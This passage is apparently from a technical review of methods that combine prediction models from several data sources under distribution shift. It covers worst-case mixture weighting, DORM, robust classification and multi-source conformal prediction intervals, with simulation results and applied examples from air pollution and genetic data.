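In practice, the analyst estimates Γ from fitted models f̂_k, and their errors distort the estimate. For instance, regularised models tend to predict values too close to the average. If a model's predictions, measured from the baseline, are 10 per cent too small, the estimate of Γ_kk is 0.9² = 0.81 times the correct value. The model seems closer to the baseline than it should be, so it tends to get too much weight.

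Wang and colleagues correct most of this error with labelled data from the environments:

1. Split each environment's data into two halves and fit a model to each half.
2. Apply each model to the half that it was not fitted to, and compute the errors f̂_l(x) − y.
3. Weight these cases by the density ratio P_T(x) / P_l(x), so that they represent the test covariates, and average f̂_k(x) [f̂_l(x) − y].
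4. Subtract this average, and the corresponding one with k and l exchanged, from the original estimate of Γ_kl.

In the example, the correction raises 0.81 to 0.99. The remaining error is the product of two models' errors, which is small if both models are fairly accurate. The correction requires overlap between the test population and every environment. But Wang and colleagues prove that the corrected predictor converges at least as fast as the uncorrected one even if the estimated density ratios do not converge to the true ones.

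The environments don't have to share individual records. Each hospital can compute its own density ratios and correction terms if it receives the test covariates and the other hospitals' models.

### Simulations and air pollution in Beijing

Wang and colleagues ran simulations with three to ten environments. They drew five covariates from normal distributions, gave each environment its own nonlinear relation between the covariates and the outcome, and shifted the covariate means in the test population. They compared their method with importance weighting, a model fitted to the pooled data, and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which optimises for the worst training environment without using test covariates.

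Their method had the highest worst-case gain for every number of environments. Because it maximises this quantity, the result mainly confirms that the estimates work. The comparison is more informative about the alternatives. When one environment had more data than the others, the results of pooling and importance weighting changed markedly, but those of the two worst-case methods hardly changed. In a separate test with three environments and 100 to 1,000 cases in each, correcting Γ reduced the errors in both the weights and the predictions, especially in larger samples.

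The real data were measurements of fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) at 12 sites in Beijing from 2013 to 2016. Many places record the weather but not pollution, so Wang and colleagues predicted pollution from covariates such as temperature, pressure and wind. They trained models at five sites and tested the combined predictor at the other seven, separately for each season of each year. The method had the highest gain at the worst of the seven sites in 15 of 16 seasons. Group DRO did slightly better in winter 2015.

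Pollution levels are always positive, so with a baseline of zero the method favours sites with low predicted pollution. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much here as it does for death rates.

### Narrowing the set of mixtures

Prior knowledge can limit the possible shares. Suppose a doctor is confident that hospital A's share is between 0.3 and 0.6. With a baseline of zero, A's weight becomes 0.6 instead of 1, and the predictions are 0.18 and 0.48. The prediction for younger patients now stays between 0.18 and 0.24 for any baseline. As the set of permitted shares shrinks towards the true ones, f* converges to the correct expected outcome.

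A prior on the shares helps only if it is right. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, the true share was 0.6 for one environment and about 0.13 for each of the other three. Restricting the shares to a small region around equal weights gave a lower gain than allowing every mixture. Centring the region on shares estimated from labelled test cases gave a higher gain, even with only 20 cases. With 100 labelled cases, a model trained on those cases alone did better than the unrestricted worst-case predictor but worse than the predictor restricted around the estimated shares.

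The covariates can also supply a centre for the region, if the analyst is willing to assume that the test population is roughly a joint mixture. Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*, propose such a method, DORM, which they first circulated in 2024. It estimates the mixture proportions from the test covariates by maximum likelihood and computes the input-level weights w_k(x) for a joint mixture. The conditional distributions that it allows for are

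(1 − s) Σ_k w_k(x) P_k(y | x) + s Σ_k q_k P_k(y | x)

where the shares q_k are arbitrary and s is at most s_max. The first part is the best guess from the covariates, and the second allows part of the population to depart from it.

DORM's solution is a weighted average of K + 1 linear models, one for each environment and one for the estimated joint mixture. The weights again minimise a quadratic form, with the mixture model's weight constrained to be at least 1 − s_max. The method uses only the mixture model when s_max = 0 and becomes the pure worst-case method for linear models when s_max = 1.

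In the two-hospital example with s_max = 0.2, DORM predicts 0.132 and 0.528 if the baseline is 0, and 0.172 and 0.568 if it is 1. Changing the baseline from one extreme to the other moves each prediction by 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the pure worst-case method.

The covariates used to estimate the proportions need not appear in the final model. In a genetic risk model, for example, the predictors are genetic variants, but diagnostic codes and laboratory results can help show which populations the patients resemble.

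In simulations with five environments, the test population was an equal mixture of two of them, except that a share s of its outcomes followed other mixtures. In the worst of 100 cases with s at 0.35, DORM's mean squared error was 0.94 times the variance of the outcome. That was 11 per cent better than an equal average of the models, 17 per cent better than the pure worst-case method and 30 per cent better than an average weighted by the estimated proportions. When s was small, the weighted average did about as well as DORM. Zhan and colleagues used 20 labelled test cases to help choose s_max, and missing the true s by up to 0.1 changed the error by less than 8 per cent.

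### Whether worst-case weights are too cautious

The main objection to worst-case weights is that they guard against mixtures the analyst has no reason to expect and lose accuracy in more likely ones. If the environments' predictors surround the baseline, the method returns the baseline and ignores the covariates. The worst-case intervals for the replication projects were also much wider than necessary.

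Zhan and colleagues found this problem in data on high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which carries cholesterol in the blood. They predicted a measure of HDL from 27 genetic variants, using men and women of European, African and Asian ancestry as six environments. The test populations were people whose ancestry was recorded as mixed, other or unknown in the UK Biobank and in Mass General Brigham (MGB), a US hospital network. The table shows the R² in per cent. In the last two columns, the 50 labelled cases available to the methods came from one institution and the test cases from the other. TransGLM, a transfer-learning method, uses the labelled cases to help fit its model.

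| Method | MGB | UK Biobank | MGB to UK Biobank | UK Biobank to MGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORM | 1.95 | 3.12 | 2.98 | 1.88 |
| Pure worst case | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| TransGLM | −3.94 | 1.50 | −2.38 | 0.95 |

The pure worst-case method shrank the genetic effects almost to zero, so it predicted nearly the same value for everyone. DORM explained several times as much of the variance, although 27 variants could not explain much in any case.

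The cautious method's R² was close to zero but positive. An equal average of the models and an average weighted by the estimated proportions both had large negative values for some groups, which means that predicting the group's average for everyone would have been better. An R² close to zero may be acceptable where a misleading prediction does more harm than an uninformative one.

The other reply is that an analyst can reduce the caution by narrowing the set of mixtures, as DORM does. But that requires information, and DORM's results here relied on 50 labelled cases to set s_max. When no labels are available, Zhan and colleagues suggest either a small value such as 0.1, if a joint mixture is plausible, or a value chosen by how well the predictions correlate with a substitute for the outcome, such as counts of diagnostic codes. Neither option can reveal that the joint mixture assumption is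 badly wrong.

### Classification with few test inputs

A small test sample adds another source of error, because Γ and the mixture proportions both depend on the test covariates. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, allow for errors in the estimated covariate distribution as well as for unknown shares. They also replace squared error with cross-entropy. Their method no longer has a solution in the form of a quadratic program, so it trains a new classifier by repeating three steps for the test inputs:

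1. Move the input's features by a distance of at most ε_1 in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.
2. Increase the shares of the environments whose predicted labels give the highest loss, but keep all the shares within a distance ε_2 of a reference value.
3. Adjust the classifier to reduce its loss on the moved input, using the mixture of the environments' predicted probabilities as the label.

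The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the first three tasks, models trained on one collection of digits recognise digits from another, with ten unlabelled test images per class. In the other three, the test images come from a group that was missing from the training data and has an unusual combination of label and background, gender or colour. The column for earlier methods excludes methods trained on labelled test images.

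| Task | Training data only | Best earlier method | New method | New method, tuned without test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to MNIST | 59.6 | 66.8 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| MNIST to USPS | 63.4 | 85.4 | 91.2 | 90.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 60.4 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 87.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 61.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 |
| CelebA (faces) | 35.5 | 63.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.9 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

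Kim and colleagues tuned the main version and the earlier methods on ten labelled test images per class. In the digit tasks, that is as many labelled images as unlabelled ones. The last column is therefore a fairer guide to performance on a population without labels. It still shows an improvement on every task, though a very small one on two of them.

For all of these tasks, Kim and colleagues created the environments by drawing ten random subsamples from a single training population. Such subsamples differ only by chance, so their mixtures cover little real variation in how outcomes depend on the covariates. Consistent with this, accuracy in one of the digit tasks with ten unlabelled images per class depended mainly on ε_1 and changed little with ε_2. The experiments are good evidence for allowing some error in the test covariates when the unlabelled sample is small, but weak evidence about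 how to combine models from different hospitals or states.

Coloured MNIST also shows a limit of every method in this group. If every environment's model relies on colour, all mixtures of those models do too, so preparing for the worst mixture cannot produce a classifier that relies on shape.

### Prediction intervals from several environments

An analyst may want an interval that contains the outcome with a given probability, rather than a single cautious prediction. Conformal prediction builds such intervals around any model's predictions. For a 90 per cent interval, the analyst computes the sizes of the model's errors on labelled cases outside its training data, finds a value that 90 per cent of them do not exceed, and adds and subtracts that value from each new prediction. Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction weights each error by the density ratio.

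The weighted version also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. If that weight exceeds 10 per cent of the total, the interval is infinitely wide. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of the training patients are older, each older patient has a weight of 50 and each younger patient about 0.5. With 100 labelled patients, one of them older, a new older patient has a third of the total weight and gets an infinite interval. With 1,000 labelled patients, the new patient's share is below 5 per cent and the interval is finite.

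Ying, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Multiple Sources*, extend the weighted version to several environments under the shared-conditional assumption. They compare two approaches:

- Pooling combines the labelled cases from all environments and weights them by the ratio of the test density to the pooled density.
- Merging builds a separate interval from each environment and keeps the values that enough of them contain. For 90 per cent coverage by majority vote, each separate interval needs 95 per cent coverage. An alternative is to keep only the values that all the intervals contain, which with five environments requires 98 per cent coverage from each.

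Merging guarantees coverage if the density ratios are known. Pooling guarantees it only approximately, because a fixed number of cases from each environment is not quite a random sample from the pooled population. The table shows results from a simulation with five environments, ten covariates and noise that varied with the input.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Finite intervals (%) | Median width of finite intervals |
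|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 85.3 | 100 | 6.55 |
| Pooled | 90.1 | 100 | 7.59 |
| Merged, majority vote | 97.7 | 80.7 | 9.74 |
| Merged, all intervals | 97.2 | 94.5 | 9.59 |

Pooling worked best because an input that is rare in one environment may be common in another. Merging was too conservative, and a fifth of the majority-vote intervals were infinite.

Pooling was less reliable for images of digits, where the density ratios depended on hundreds of learned features. With 512 features and a target of 95 per cent, its coverage on one collection of images fell to between 91.6 and 93.4 per cent. Ying and colleagues had trained the network that produced these features partly on data from the test collection, an advantage that an analyst with an unlabelled population would not have.

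These intervals widen where labelled data are scarce, but they do not account for differences in outcomes between environments. If four hospitals agree and the test hospital behaves like the fifth, a majority vote may exclude the outcomes that occur there. Under Wang and colleagues' mixture assumption, the union of the hospitals' weighted 90 per cent intervals is a safe alternative. Each interval covers at least 90 per cent of outcomes that follow its own hospital's conditional distribution, so the union covers at least 90 per cent under any mixture of these distributions. If one hospital's interval for the length of a patient's stay is 2 to 6 days and another's is 4 to 9 days, the union is 2 to 9 days. The union is wide because the hospitals disagree and the covariates cannot be used to determine which of them is right.
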